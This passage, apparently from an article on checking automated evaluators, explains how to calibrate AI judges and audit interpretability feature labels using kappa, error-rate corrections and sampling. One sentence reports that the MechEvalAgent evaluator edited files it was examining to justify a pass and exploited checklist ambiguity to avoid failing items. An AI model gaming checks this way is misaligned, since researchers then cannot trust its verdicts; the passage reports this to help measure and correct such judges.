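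MechEvalAgent can't detect a badly chosen experiment that the researchers carried out and reported properly. For example, if the company compared its two models on different customers, the conclusion would be wrong even though the code ran and the numbers matched.

### Calibrating the judges

Automated evaluators have faults too. In early trials, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was supposed to examine to justify a pass, and it tended to use ambiguity in the checklist to avoid a negative verdict. Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such an evaluator. Measuring how well its verdicts agree with people's is a reasonable start, although simple agreement can be misleading.

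Suppose that people accept 90 of 100 descriptions. A judge that accepts all 100 agrees with them 90% of the time without having read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For this judge, observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 90%, so κ = 0. Khan and colleagues report κ = 0.76 between people and the language models that graded HyVE's component descriptions, and κ = 0.83 between two people.

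MechEvalAgent's agreement with people needs the same correction. It marked 118 checklist items as failures, about a quarter of the total. People marked 87, so they must have passed roughly 82%. An evaluator that passed every item would therefore agree with people about 82% of the time, while MechEvalAgent agreed with them 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the type of study. MechEvalAgent also found 67 of the 87 failures that people recorded, which is much better evidence that it works.

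If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its totals. Say that a judge accepts 90% of the right labels and 40% of the wrong ones, and that it accepts 65% of the labels in a dictionary. The share of labels that are really right is

(0.65 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 50%

Without the correction, the estimate would have been that about two thirds of the labels were right. The correction improves only the total and doesn't identify which accepted labels are wrong.

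Measuring how often the judge accepts wrong labels requires enough wrong labels to test it on. If a person checks 150 random labels and finds 15 that are wrong, and the judge accepted six of those 15, the estimated rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 64%. Researchers can easily create more wrong labels by attaching descriptions to features they don't belong to. These are easier to reject than subtle mistakes, so researchers should also test the judge on near misses, such as "mentions refunds" in place of "promises a refund".

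### Auditing labels by hand

People still have to supply the verdicts that calibrate the judge, but they can estimate how many labels are wrong from a fairly small random sample. If 15 labels out of 150 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 16%. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, that means between 8,000 and 21,000 wrong labels. Checking 150 labels at five minutes each takes less than two working days. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dictionary size, so the same audit would work for 16 million features.

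If an auditor checks n labels and finds no errors, the upper end of the 95% interval for the error rate is about 3/n. If she checks 300, she can be fairly confident that no more than 1% of the labels in this dictionary are wrong, but that could still be as many as 1,311 labels.

The auditor can also be too lenient. People readily find patterns even in random directions, so she may well accept a wrong label that looks plausible. The labels she judges should include some decoys, such as labels that belong to other features, and she should not know which ones they are. If she accepts many decoys, finding few errors among the other labels is weak evidence that those labels are correct.

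Random audits are bad at finding rare errors. If one label in 10,000 has a particular fault, the chance that a sample of 150 includes one is

1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1.5%

She would have to read about 30,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing one, which would take more than a year. Yet a dictionary of this size would contain about 13 such labels, and one of them might belong to the feature the company uses to detect fraud.

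To find these faulty labels, the auditor needs a second sample from places where errors are likely or would do the most harm. She could pick labels on which two explainers disagree, features whose scores change a lot with a different draw of examples, or features someone plans to use as an alarm. If such rules flag 1% of the dictionary, or 1,311 labels, and catch 10 of the 13 faulty ones, then reading 150 of the flagged labels at random raises her chance of finding at least one fault from 1.5% to about 70%. She should keep the two samples separate when she reports an error rate, because including the flagged labels would overstate the rate for the whole dictionary.
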